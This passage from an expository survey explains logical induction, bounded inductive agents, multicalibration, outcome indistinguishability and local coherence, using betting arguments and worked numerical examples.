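The same is true of relations between claims. The forecaster may have no idea whether the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but on day n its prices for the three claims add up to nearly 1. In general, if an efficient program can list linear relations that hold among the truth values of certain sentences, the prices come to approximately satisfy those relations long before anyone can settle the sentences. The doctor's six prices for genes and pairs of genes break such a relation. A logical inductor could quote prices like these for a while, but it couldn't keep making the same mistake about one disease after another.

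A result about sequences that look random applies to Savage's problem. Let the nth sentence be that a certain remote digit of π is a 7, with the positions growing so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if, for every efficient method of selecting infinitely many of the sentences, including methods that use the forecaster's own prices, one in ten of the selected sentences is true in the long run. If the sequence is pseudorandom, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1. Each price later moves to 0 or 1, once the deductive process has reached that digit.

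No one has proved that remote digits of π are pseudorandom, but no one knows an efficient way to predict them either. If they are pseudorandom, the criterion requires the price of each of the ten numerals to tend to 0.1, even though such prices have a neutral rate of sure loss of 0.9.

A logical inductor is also calibrated, with a qualification. Suppose sentences come in blocks of one, ten, 100 and so on, and a single remote digit decides whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A price of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence. But after a long true block, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block is false, that share falls below 10%. The forecaster therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, even though its prices are sensible. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average price keeps returning to the average truth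 value, and that it converges to that value if the frequency of true sentences converges.

### A guarantee without a deadline

All of these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a forecaster satisfies the criterion. A logical inductor could price every sentence at 0 on each of the first million days and still be a logical inductor. Traders could take a large but finite amount of money from it on those days.

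No finite record of prices can therefore show that a forecaster violates the criterion. Even after watching a forecaster for ten years, an observer cannot tell from the definition alone whether to trust it tomorrow. The rate of sure loss, by contrast, applies to a single list of prices on a single day.

No one can repair this by attaching a general deadline either. Suppose a computer could work out, for each sentence and each margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. Then it could also decide whether any sentence was provable, by searching for a proof while also checking smaller and smaller margins for a day after the deadline on which the price was still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough.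 But no computer can decide provability for a theory like Peano arithmetic, so no such deadline is computable.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a particular task.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept most of this. They say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and shifts weight to those that predict well. No computer can run it, but the method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones became common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope for a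 similar method for uncertainty about logic, with experts that look for faults in the combined forecast instead of making their own.

The criterion permits any finite loss, but the particular algorithm in the construction limits the profit of trader k with cap b to 3 × 2^(k+b) euros, so a trader early in the list with a small cap can't take much. This guarantee applies in finite time, but it is weak because the order of the list is arbitrary and the limit doubles with each place. A simple and effective trader that happens to be number 1,000 has practically no limit.

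### Prices that never change

A forecaster that quoted a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would fail the criterion, even though those prices are coherent and make full use of every proof. This is a result about the criterion and not a practical shortcut, because no computer could produce those prices for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

Suppose the language includes an endless series of yes-or-no claims that the axioms do not constrain. The first m claims could turn out in 2ᵐ ways. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ descriptions of how they turn out is true, so the fixed prices of these descriptions must add up to 1. Otherwise, a trader could make the same Dutch book every day. At least one description therefore costs no more than 1/2ᵐ.

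A trader works through all the descriptions in turn. Each day it sells yesterday's tickets and spends one euro on tickets for the next description. Because prices are fixed, it always gets its euro back, so it can never lose more than one euro. When m is 10, at least one of the 1,024 descriptions costs at most a thousandth of a euro, so the trader holds over 1,000 tickets on the day it reaches that description. In a plausible world where the description is true, those tickets are worth over 1,000 euros. This value grows without limit as m grows, so the trader exploits the forecaster. When prices move, the same trader risks selling for less than it paid, and it can't repeat this strategy forever on one euro.

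The critic who found this result thought it showed that the criterion is too strong. The forecaster loses no money to the trader, whose wealth consists of long shots that it resells the next day at the price it paid. The critic suggested two changes to the definition. One would count a trader's profits only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require its net worth to tend to infinity in some world, instead of rising briefly and falling back.

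Someone soon pointed out that fixed prices would still fail under the second change alone, though they would pass under both changes together. At fixed coherent prices, the trader's net worth on any day averages zero over the worlds, weighted by the probabilities that the prices express. If net worth can't fall below −b, the probability that it is at least C on a given day is at most b/(b + C). So the probability that net worth tends to infinity is zero.

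But a criterion that accepts fixed prices may seem too weak, since a forecaster that never changes its prices isn't learning. It can pass only if someone has fitted its prices to one deductive process beforehand. One defender of the theory replied that the criterion should apply to a pricing rule, which takes the proofs so far as its input, and that the rule should succeed for every deductive process. Fixed prices would then fail, because if one process proves a claim and another refutes it, no single price can be right for both. The algorithm with the trading firm meets this stricter requirement, because it works for any deductive process it is given.

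The defender added that, under this requirement, exactly the same rules satisfy both the original definition and a relaxed one that allows fixed prices. If so, the choice between them matters little. However, the proof is unpublished, and the defender was describing it from memory.

A different criticism is that the theory assumes the logic it seems to derive. The prices of A and "not A" converge to a sum of 1 because a trader holding a ticket on each has exactly one euro in every plausible world. That is true only because the definition requires plausible worlds to obey the usual rules for "not", so success in the market is no independent reason to accept those rules. De Finetti's argument relies on possible worlds in the same way, so this weakness isn't specific to logical induction. An unpublished variant uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true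 or false, and there the two prices need not add up to 1.

A more recent sketch doesn't assume a particular logic. Traders deal in goods of any kind with prices between 0 and 1, and the logic consists of the exchanges that a market maker could always offer without risk. For example, it can always give a ticket on "rain and wind" in exchange for a ticket on "rain", since the ticket it receives pays out whenever the one it gives away does. The sketch doesn't include a full construction or proofs.

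### From prices to decisions

A forecaster needs a rule for turning its prices into decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that choosing the option with the highest expected value at the current prices fails for logical inductors. If the agent never takes an option, no result ever corrects a wrong price for the reward that option would have given. Choosing at random now and then would help, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomize.

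They replace the traders with hypotheses about how to act. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate of the reward. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
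- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The agent can therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it has evidence that such promises are unreliable. The theory never refers to the reward of an option that the agent didn't take.

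Bets on π show how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent chooses between a sure reward x, which varies by round, and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x. The reward always equals the promise, so after some point the agent's estimate must always be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so the agent can't reject this hypothesis forever either. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

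In the limit, the estimate must be at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the estimates can't be too high on average, the agent has to earn that much. To do so, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure reward when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent comes to earn an average of 0.6 per round, compared with 0.5 if it always took the same option.

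Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. These allowances add up to an unlimited total over time, so a hypothesis that keeps promising more than it can afford to bid must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

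The total allowance also caps the agent's total overestimation, because the winners can't pay out more than they have received in rewards and allowances. This cap is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.0016 per round. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

An agent of this kind avoids sure losses in the long run. If some option in each round guarantees at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's average reward in the long run will be at least the average guarantee. An agent that can always decline a bet therefore does no worse on average than if it had declined them all. As with logical inductors, the agent may lose any finite amount before then.

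The theory also covers choices that depend on predictions of the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to take and would then prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

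When two such agents play a game against each other, the conditions permit many outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle on cooperating almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a high reward has to be tested, but the other player may happen to defect in the same rounds, and then the reward is lower than predicted. More generally, the agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself with a fixed action. The conditions also allow mutual defection, so they don't narrow down the expected outcome much.

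The agent's estimates apply only to the options it takes, and the two conditions don't require these estimates to be consistent with one another as probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could also imply the kinds of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for prices.

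## Requiring that predictions pass every efficient statistical test

A logical inductor can assign inaccurate probabilities to every claim for a million days and still meet its standard. A bank or a hospital needs a guarantee that covers today's predictions, with a stated margin of error. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, two closely related proposals from theoretical computer science, offer such a guarantee. Each takes a fixed population of cases and a limited collection of statistical tests, and requires the forecaster's probabilities to pass every test within a small margin.

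### Accuracy within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to protect against unfair predictions. In one example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage, and 30% of the people in a disadvantaged community would repay. A learning algorithm optimized for profit elsewhere might give everyone in the community a probability of 0.3. These predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, but the members most likely to repay lose their chance of a loan, even if a simple rule could identify them from the bank's data.

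The forecaster here is a predictor, a fixed function that gives each individual i a probability pᵢ. Let pᵢ* be the true probability of i's outcome, given the information in the data. Nobody observes these true probabilities, and they may all be 0 or 1. For a collection C of groups, the predictor can be held to two requirements, one stronger than the other.

- Multiaccuracy within α: for every group S in C, the average of pᵢ over S differs from the average of pᵢ* over S by at most α.
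- Multicalibration within α: for every group S in C and every value v, the members of S with prediction v have an average pᵢ* within α of v. The definition exempts values that few members receive, provided that these values together cover at most a fraction α of the group.

Suppose every member of a group has a true probability of 1/2, and a predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Its average prediction is correct for the group, but it gives opposite predictions to people with the same true probability. Multicalibration rules this out because the members with prediction 1 have an average true probability of only 1/2.

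The margin has to apply within each set of people who share a prediction, however small the set. If the definition limited each set's error as a share of the whole population, a predictor could pass by assigning people random predictions from so many different values that each set would be too small for its error to exceed the limit.

Multicalibration depends on the choice of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues want groups that a limited computation can recognise from the data in advance, such as people who share four particular attributes. At the extreme, the collection C contains every large group that a small circuit can recognise. The groups can overlap and need not be defined by race or gender.

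They exclude other groups because an auditor who has seen the outcomes can always find a group that did better than predicted, such as the people who repaid. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten days a rain probability of 0.8 in one city and 0.2 in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The first city's mayor might complain that its two sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than equally sunny days in the second city, but nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand.

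### Real and simulated outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from a different question: what a probability means for an event that happens only once, such as a particular patient's survival. They use the predictor to simulate outcomes. For each individual i, a computer draws an outcome that is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher is an algorithm A that receives an individual and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a class of distinguishers and a margin ε, if for every A in the class

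|Pr[A accepts i with its real outcome] − Pr[A accepts i with its simulated outcome]| ≤ ε,

where i is a random individual. The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. Unlike the tests in Sandroni's theorem, a distinguisher has no passing grade, and a predictor fails if A accepts its simulated outcomes either too rarely or too often.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a population in which the outcome is certain for half the people and impossible for the rest. Suppose no efficient algorithm can guess which half someone belongs to much better than a coin toss. Then a predictor that gives everyone 1/2 passes every efficient test, because any test with a noticeable advantage could be used to guess people's halves.

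Each of these predictions is still off by 0.5. Someone who could separate the halves would buy a $1 ticket at 50 cents for each certain case, sell one at the same price for each impossible case, and make 50 cents on every bet. Under this standard, those profits don't count against the forecaster, because the bettor isn't efficient. The same standard applies to someone who assigns probability 0.1 to each possible value of a remote digit of π.

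The standard also does not identify the true probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) compares two explanations of rainfall that nobody could tell apart using any record of rain, if the only information about a day is its date. In the first, every day has a rain probability of 1/2. In the second, God chose half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest.

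A stricter standard would let the tester compare the predictions with the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues show that this standard is too strict. One simple test takes a real outcome o and a stated probability p, and rejects with probability |o − p|. In the population with hidden halves, it never rejects the true probabilities, but it rejects the prediction of 1/2 half the time. If the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, a predictor can pass this one test only if it is close to the truth for almost everyone.

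### What the tester may see

A tester's power also depends on its access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. They define four levels of access.

1. No access: the board sees a patient's file and an outcome, which may be real or simulated.
2. Sample access: the board also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
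3. Oracle access: the board can ask for the program's prediction for any other patient, and can choose its questions after seeing the case.
4. Code access: the board can read the program itself.

Indistinguishability with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and with sample access it is equivalent to multicalibration. Each group defines a no-access test that accepts when the individual belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. The test's advantage is the group's share of the population times the error in the group's average prediction. If a group makes up 10% of the population and its average prediction is off by 0.05, the advantage is 0.005. A margin of ε = αγ therefore guarantees multiaccuracy within α for groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population.

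Conversely, each test defines two groups, the individuals for whom it would accept outcome 1 and those for whom it would accept outcome 0. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the errors in these groups' average predictions, so multiaccuracy within ε/2 keeps the advantage within ε. Checking whether an individual belongs to either group takes about as much computation as running the test.

For sample access, the proof also divides each group by the prediction its members receive. The equivalence still holds, but the margins differ a lot between its two directions. If predictions take m values, multicalibration within ε/4 guarantees a margin of ε against the tests, while the proof of the converse requires a margin of α²γ/m. If α and γ are both 0.1 and m is 10, the required margin is 0.0001.

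Oracle access can reveal contradictions that sample access misses. Suppose a forecaster prices many unrelated claims and their negations. It prices every negation at 0.5, but prices half of the claims at 0.7 and the other half at 0.3. The claims priced at 0.7 are true 70% of the time, and those priced at 0.3 are true 30% of the time. Their negations are therefore true 30% and 70% of the time, so 50% overall. The forecaster is calibrated at every price, although the two prices in a pair never add up to 1.

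A tester that sees only one claim and its price can gain nothing if nothing else about the claim reveals which kind of pair it came from. But a tester that can also ask for the negation's price would buy a ticket priced at 0.5 if the negation costs 0.3 and sell one if the negation costs 0.7, gaining 20 cents on average each time. The same strategy works for larger Dutch books. Suppose claims come in separate groups of k, and a tester can efficiently compute a book for each group with stakes of at most one ticket. The tester can then look up the other prices in the group and make only the book's trade on the claim it was given. Its average gain per case is the average guaranteed profit divided by k.

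A tester gains this power by choosing its questions after seeing the case. Dwork and colleagues prove that asking questions in advance gives no extra power to tests that are circuits, if the tester keeps only a short summary of the answers. This is because a designer can build that summary into a circuit with sample access. They conclude that people who audit risk scores for the courts should be able to query the program, not just inspect its past predictions. However, a predictor may have to be much larger than the tests to pass them when they have oracle or code access.

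### Tests as bettors

Every distinguisher corresponds to a bettor who trades at most one ticket per case at the predicted probability. Where the test accepts only the outcome 1, the bettor buys a ticket. Where it accepts only the outcome 0, the bettor sells one. If the outcome doesn't affect the test's answer, the bettor doesn't trade. Let δᵢ be this stake, which is 1, −1 or 0. The bettor's average profit is the average of

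δᵢ(pᵢ* − pᵢ),

and this equals the rate at which the test accepts real outcomes minus the rate at which it accepts simulated ones. For a case where the bettor buys, for instance, the test accepts the real outcome with probability pᵢ* and the simulated one with probability pᵢ.

If a bettor's average profit is negative, a bettor who takes the other side gains what the first bettor loses. Outcome indistinguishability within ε therefore means that none of these bettors, on either side, can gain more than ε per case on average. Conversely, any rule for buying, selling or staying out defines a test.

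Like Skeptic, and unlike de Finetti's exploiter, this bettor makes bets whose profit depends on what actually happens. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who quotes 0.5 every day is coherent but loses 30 cents a day on average to a bettor who sells them one ticket a day. Indistinguishability therefore requires accuracy as well as consistency. Unlike coherence, it allows contradictions that no test in the class can find.

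The margin also applies to each case separately, so the total gain has no limit. With ε at 0.1, a bettor could gain nine cents per case, or about 900 euros over 10,000 cases. An efficient trader could not keep doing this against a logical inductor. ε must therefore be small in applications with many bets.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, survey recent work that measures miscalibration by comparing real and simulated outcomes. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its predictions paired with real outcomes have the same distribution as its predictions paired with simulated outcomes. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between each prediction and how often the event happens when the predictor gives it. Gopalan and Hu prove that this equals the highest average profit a bettor can make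 when they see only the prediction and can buy or sell at most one ticket. For example, if the forecast is 0.7 on half the days and 0.2 on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the 0.7 days and 30% of the 0.2 days, the error is 0.1. A bettor who sells on the 0.7 days and buys on the 0.2 days gains ten cents a day on average.

This measure can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. Suppose rain is certain on half of all days and impossible on the rest, and a forecaster gives every day a 0.5 chance of rain. The error is zero. If the forecaster changes to 0.499 on the rainy days and 0.501 on the dry ones, the error becomes 0.501, because a bettor can now tell the rainy days from the dry ones by the forecast.

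As with Oakes' example, one remedy is to exclude bettors who react to tiny price differences. Smooth calibration error is defined using only bettors whose stakes change gradually with the prediction. If the stake can change by no more than the prediction does, the best bettor in this example gains about a twentieth of a cent per day. No known measure of calibration error has all four properties that Gopalan and Hu say one should have: supporting good decisions, being efficient to estimate, changing little when the predictions change slightly, and extending to more than two outcomes.

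### Correcting a predictor until it passes

Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a predictor for any of the four levels of access. It extends the method that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used for multicalibration.

1. Give everyone a probability of 1/2.
2. For each test in the class, compare how often it accepts real and simulated outcomes. Call the difference Δ.
3. If no Δ is larger than ε in size, stop.
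4. Otherwise, take a test with a larger Δ and add (Δ/2)δᵢ to each prediction, where δᵢ is the corresponding bettor's stake. Cut off any result below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

The correction raises the price where a successful bettor was buying and lowers it where the bettor was selling. For a losing bettor, Δ is negative and the correction moves the price in the opposite direction.

To see that the algorithm must stop, consider the average of (pᵢ* − pᵢ)², the predictor's squared error. Expanding the square shows that a correction lowers this error by at least

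Δ × (average of δᵢ(pᵢ* − pᵢ)) − (Δ²/4) × (average of δᵢ²).

The first average is the bettor's profit per case, which is Δ. The second is at most 1. So the error falls by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 never moves them further from the truth. The error was at most 1/4 when every prediction was 1/2, and it can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections.

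With ε at 0.1, that is 33 corrections. If the tests are circuits of size s with either no access or sample access, each correction runs one of them twice, once for each possible outcome, and does some arithmetic that Dwork and colleagues assume takes at most s gates. A correction therefore adds at most 3s gates. For tests of 1,000 gates, the finished predictor could have about 100,000 gates with ε at 0.1 and ten million with ε at 0.01, ignoring the effects of rounding. In general, its size is O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε², however complicated the process that produces the real outcomes.

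Suppose a group makes up 40% of the population and its members have a true probability of 0.9, while everyone else has 0.5. If the group's predictions start at 0.5 and ε is 0.1, a test for this group has an initial advantage of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The algorithm raises the group's predictions to 0.58, then 0.644, then about 0.695. It stops there because the advantage has fallen to about 0.08, which is below ε, even though the group's predictions are still 0.2 too low. To bring them within 0.05 of the truth, ε would have to be 0.02.

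The algorithm can also start from an existing predictor, such as a neural network, instead of from 1/2. Every correction still lowers the squared error, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that multicalibration, unlike many definitions of fairness, sacrifices almost no accuracy. They don't claim that it removes injustice already in the data. If the data record only whether an applicant belongs to the community, no test can pick out its reliable members.

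New data can lead to further corrections. A genome identifies nearly everyone uniquely, but a bank can't tell from it whether they will repay a loan. If the bank later adds financial records, tests that use them may find errors in the predictions, and the algorithm can continue from its current predictor. Each further correction lowers the squared error, so the number of corrections is limited even if the bank keeps adding data.

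### Finding a test that fails

The size bound shows that a small predictor exists, but finding it may take much longer than running it. In each round, the algorithm has to search the class for a test that the predictor fails. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four attributes. A computer can check that many one by one, but it couldn't check every possible circuit of 1,000 gates.

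Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner is given labelled examples and a guarantee that some rule in a class correlates with the labels. The learner must find a rule, inside or outside the class, that also correlates with them to some extent. Efficient methods exist for some structured classes, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any general method must grow at least as a fixed power of the number of groups.

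The amount of data is a smaller problem, because the number of observed outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. For the 63 million groups, the natural logarithm is about 18. But the algorithm can't simply reuse the same outcomes in every round, because its later tests depend on earlier results and could fit chance patterns in the sample. It can collect new outcomes each round or use methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's data can affect the results.

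### Decisions with one set of predictions

People can act on predictions that pass these tests as if they were the true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu use the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying it on a dry day costs €0.10 and being without it in the rain costs €0.90. Someone who knows the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, and on average will lose exactly the amount calculated from the forecasts.

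But that loss may be needlessly high. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who always says 0.2 is calibrated, but someone who follows these forecasts carries the umbrella every day and loses an average of eight cents a day. Suppose half the days are cloudy in the morning and it rains only on those. Someone who carries the umbrella only on cloudy days loses an average of three cents a day. Multicalibration for the group of cloudy days would require forecasts near 0.4 on cloudy days and near 0 on clear days, and someone who follows those forecasts would carry the umbrella only when it is cloudy.

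*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies a general guarantee of this kind, called omniprediction. A predictor is an omnipredictor for a collection of loss functions and a class of decision rules if, for every loss in the collection, taking the action that would be best if the predictions were true gives an average loss at most ε higher than that of the best rule in the class. The same predictor has to work for every loss in the collection, including those of users who appear after it is finished.

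The reasoning is similar to that for decisions based on defensive forecasts. A test calculates how much more a given rule loses than the action the predictions recommend. With simulated outcomes, this difference can't be negative on average. If the average changes by at most ε with real outcomes, the recommended actions lose at most ε more than the rule on average.

The always-0.2 forecaster fails this test. Carrying the umbrella only on cloudy days would lose 13 cents a day under its simulated outcomes, but actually loses 3. For any rule, the real loss minus the simulated loss equals the profit of a bettor whose stake is the rule's loss if it rains minus its loss if it stays dry. For the cloudy-day rule, this bettor buys 0.9 tickets on clear days and sells 0.1 on cloudy ones, losing ten cents a day on average. Whoever takes the other side earns that amount, so the failure that leads to a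 bad decision also allows a profitable bet against the forecaster.

The 2022 work that introduced omniprediction showed that multicalibration is enough for every convex loss that changes at a limited rate. Gopalan and colleagues explain that it is not always enough for non-convex losses. They also show that a weaker condition is enough for any bounded loss if the decision rules give only yes-or-no answers, as the umbrella rule does. The predictions then need only ordinary calibration over the whole population and multiaccuracy for the groups that the rules define. This combination is also enough for the losses used in linear and logistic regression. An algorithm can achieve it by alternately correcting the group averages and recalibrating the predictions, which takes less computation than achieving multicalibration.

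An omnipredictor may give poor decisions if every rule in the comparison class is poor. In the population with hidden halves, predicting 1/2 leads to decisions as good as those of any efficient rule, but someone who could separate the halves would do much better.

### When two predictors disagree

Two predictors can both be multicalibrated for a given collection of groups and still give the same person very different probabilities. Roth and colleagues show that the predictors' owners can use such a disagreement to improve at least one of the predictors.

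Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and another gives 0.8 on even dates and 0.2 on odd ones. On even dates the true frequency can't be close to both 0.5 and 0.8, so at least one forecaster is off by 0.15 or more. They can count the rainy even dates and shift the wrong forecasts by their average error. Even dates are about half of all days, so this lowers that forecaster's average squared error by at least 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011. They can then do the same for any other large group of days on which they disagree. Since every correction lowers the error of one of them, they soon agree closely on almost every day.

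This matters when equally accurate models would lead to different decisions about a loan or parole. If two predictors have the same squared error but sometimes disagree, their average has a lower error than either, so neither was the best available unless the user insists on a type of model that excludes the average. Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. For example, in the population with hidden halves, two forecasters who both predict 1/2 agree from the start.

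It also does not guarantee agreement about any particular person. If two models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, someone in the remaining 1% may receive conflicting predictions. Because such cases are few, Roth and colleagues suggest sending them to a panel of experts or giving the person the more favourable prediction.

Philip Dawid proved a stronger result for infinite sequences in 1985. Computable forecasts that are calibrated on every computable selection of cases must agree in the limit. As with logical induction, there is no bound on how long agreement takes, and two such forecasters can differ substantially on any finite set of data.

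### Estimates for mathematical questions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a parallel standard for mathematical questions, the optimal polynomial-time estimator. The estimator approximates a function that may be hard to compute, such as one that is 1 if a formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, on questions drawn from a specified distribution for each size. An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably lower average squared error as the questions grow.

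This standard, too, has an equivalent in bets. Let f be the true answer. If an efficient bettor with stakes δ between −1 and 1 gains Δ on average at P's prices, then P + Δδ is also an efficient estimator, and its squared error is lower by at least Δ². So P wasn't optimal. Conversely, suppose another estimator Q has a lower squared error than P. The amount by which it is lower equals

2 × (average of (Q − P)(f − P)) − (average of (Q − P)²).

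A bettor who stakes Q − P on each question earns the first average, which must be at least half the improvement. An optimal estimator is therefore one against which no efficient bettor can make a noticeable average profit.

In outcome indistinguishability, the predictor can be larger than the tests by a factor of about 1/ε². Here the estimator and its bettors only have to run in polynomial time, so adding a bettor's stake to an estimator gives another polynomial-time estimator. But each improvement might raise the power of n in the running time, so an optimal estimator isn't guaranteed to exist for every problem. Kosoy and Appel prove that one exists in some settings.

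If no efficient algorithm can predict remote digits of π better than chance, then always estimating 0.1 is optimal for the claim that a randomly chosen one is a 7. A logical inductor's prices for such claims also tend to 0.1, but they do so over a sequence of days, whereas Kosoy and Appel's standard is based on an estimator's average error over all questions of a given size. Meeting that standard therefore guarantees little about any single question, and an optimal estimator could be badly wrong on a rare kind of question with little effect on its average error.

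## Requiring consistency only within small groups of claims

Logical induction and outcome indistinguishability limit how long an exploiter may compute. Another way to weaken the standard is to limit how many claims an exploiter may bet on at once.

Prices are k-locally coherent if no Dutch book uses at most k of the claims. By de Finetti's theorem, this means that for every group of at most k claims, some probability distribution reproduces the prices in that group. The distribution can differ from group to group. With k = 2, the prices of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. With k = 3, the prices of "Spain wins and it rains" and "Spain wins and it stays dry" must also add up to the price of "Spain wins".

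### Checking k claims at a time

The largest sure profit per ticket from books of at most k claims cannot fall as k grows, because an exploiter who can combine four claims can also use a book of three. Once k reaches the total number of claims, this profit equals the neutral rate of sure loss. For the doctor's six prices for genes and pairs of genes, the profit is zero up to k = 5 and 1/30 at k = 6. De Bona and Finger's equality between sure profit and distance applies to each group separately, so the largest profit for a given k is also the largest sup-norm distance from coherence of any group of k claims.

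Checking every group of k claims takes polynomial time when k is fixed, because the number of groups grows no faster than the kth power of the number of claims. For example, 1,000 claims contain about 166 million groups of three. Each group has at most eight patterns of true and false, so a computer can check it by solving a small linear program. The exponent grows with k, however, and with no limit on k the problem is the full coherence check, which is NP-complete.

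This calculation assumes that the computer can tell which patterns are possible within a group. If each claim mentions only a few variables, it can do this by trying every combination of their values. If the claims are long formulas, even a pair can be too hard to check. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) gives the example of two claims whose prices add up to more than 1. These prices are incoherent if the claims cannot both be true, but deciding whether they can is NP-hard. Savage's digit of π raises the same problem with a single claim. Limiting the size of the groups therefore helps only if the logical relations within them are easy to recognise.

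### A ring of odd length

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each vote yes or no on a motion. A forecaster quotes a price of 1 euro for a ticket on each of three claims: that Ann and Bob vote differently, that Bob and Carol do, and that Carol and Ann do. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. An exploiter who sells the forecaster one ticket on each claim collects three euros in total and pays out at most two, for a sure profit of at least 1/3 of a euro per ticket.

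The same thing happens with any odd number n of voters around a table, if the forecaster quotes 1 for every claim that two neighbours vote differently. The vote must change an even number of times around the table to return to where it began, and n is odd, so at least one pair of neighbours agrees. If we leave out any one pair, the votes can alternate around the rest of the table, so all the other pairs can differ. Every group of n − 1 claims is therefore coherent, and a winning book must include all n. Selling one ticket on each claim earns at least one euro, or 1/n per ticket.

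No other book guarantees a larger profit per ticket. If exactly one pair agrees, and each pair is equally likely to be that one, every claim has probability 1 − 1/n, so the original prices are only 1/n from coherence. With 101 voters, the sure profit is 1/101, just under one cent per ticket.

In this family, larger books pay less and are harder to find by searching through groups. A set of 1,000 claims contains more than 10¹⁴⁰ groups of 101. But an exploiter that notices the claims form a ring doesn't need to search. It can assign Ann a vote, alternate votes around the table and see that the last pair agrees.

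Pricing more claims can also expose the forecaster to smaller books. Suppose it adds prices for whether Ann votes differently from each of the 98 people who are not her neighbours. These claims divide the ring of 101 into 99 triangles, each with Ann at one corner. If every triangle were coherent, the prices for Ann differing from each person would alternate between 1 and 0 around the table, starting at 1 for one neighbour and ending at 0 for the other. But the forecaster has priced that last claim at 1, so at least one triangle is incoherent, whatever the added prices are. The forecaster can choose those prices so that no triangle yields more than 1/297 per ticket, but the exploiter now has only 99 triangles to check.

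### Relaxing the polytope

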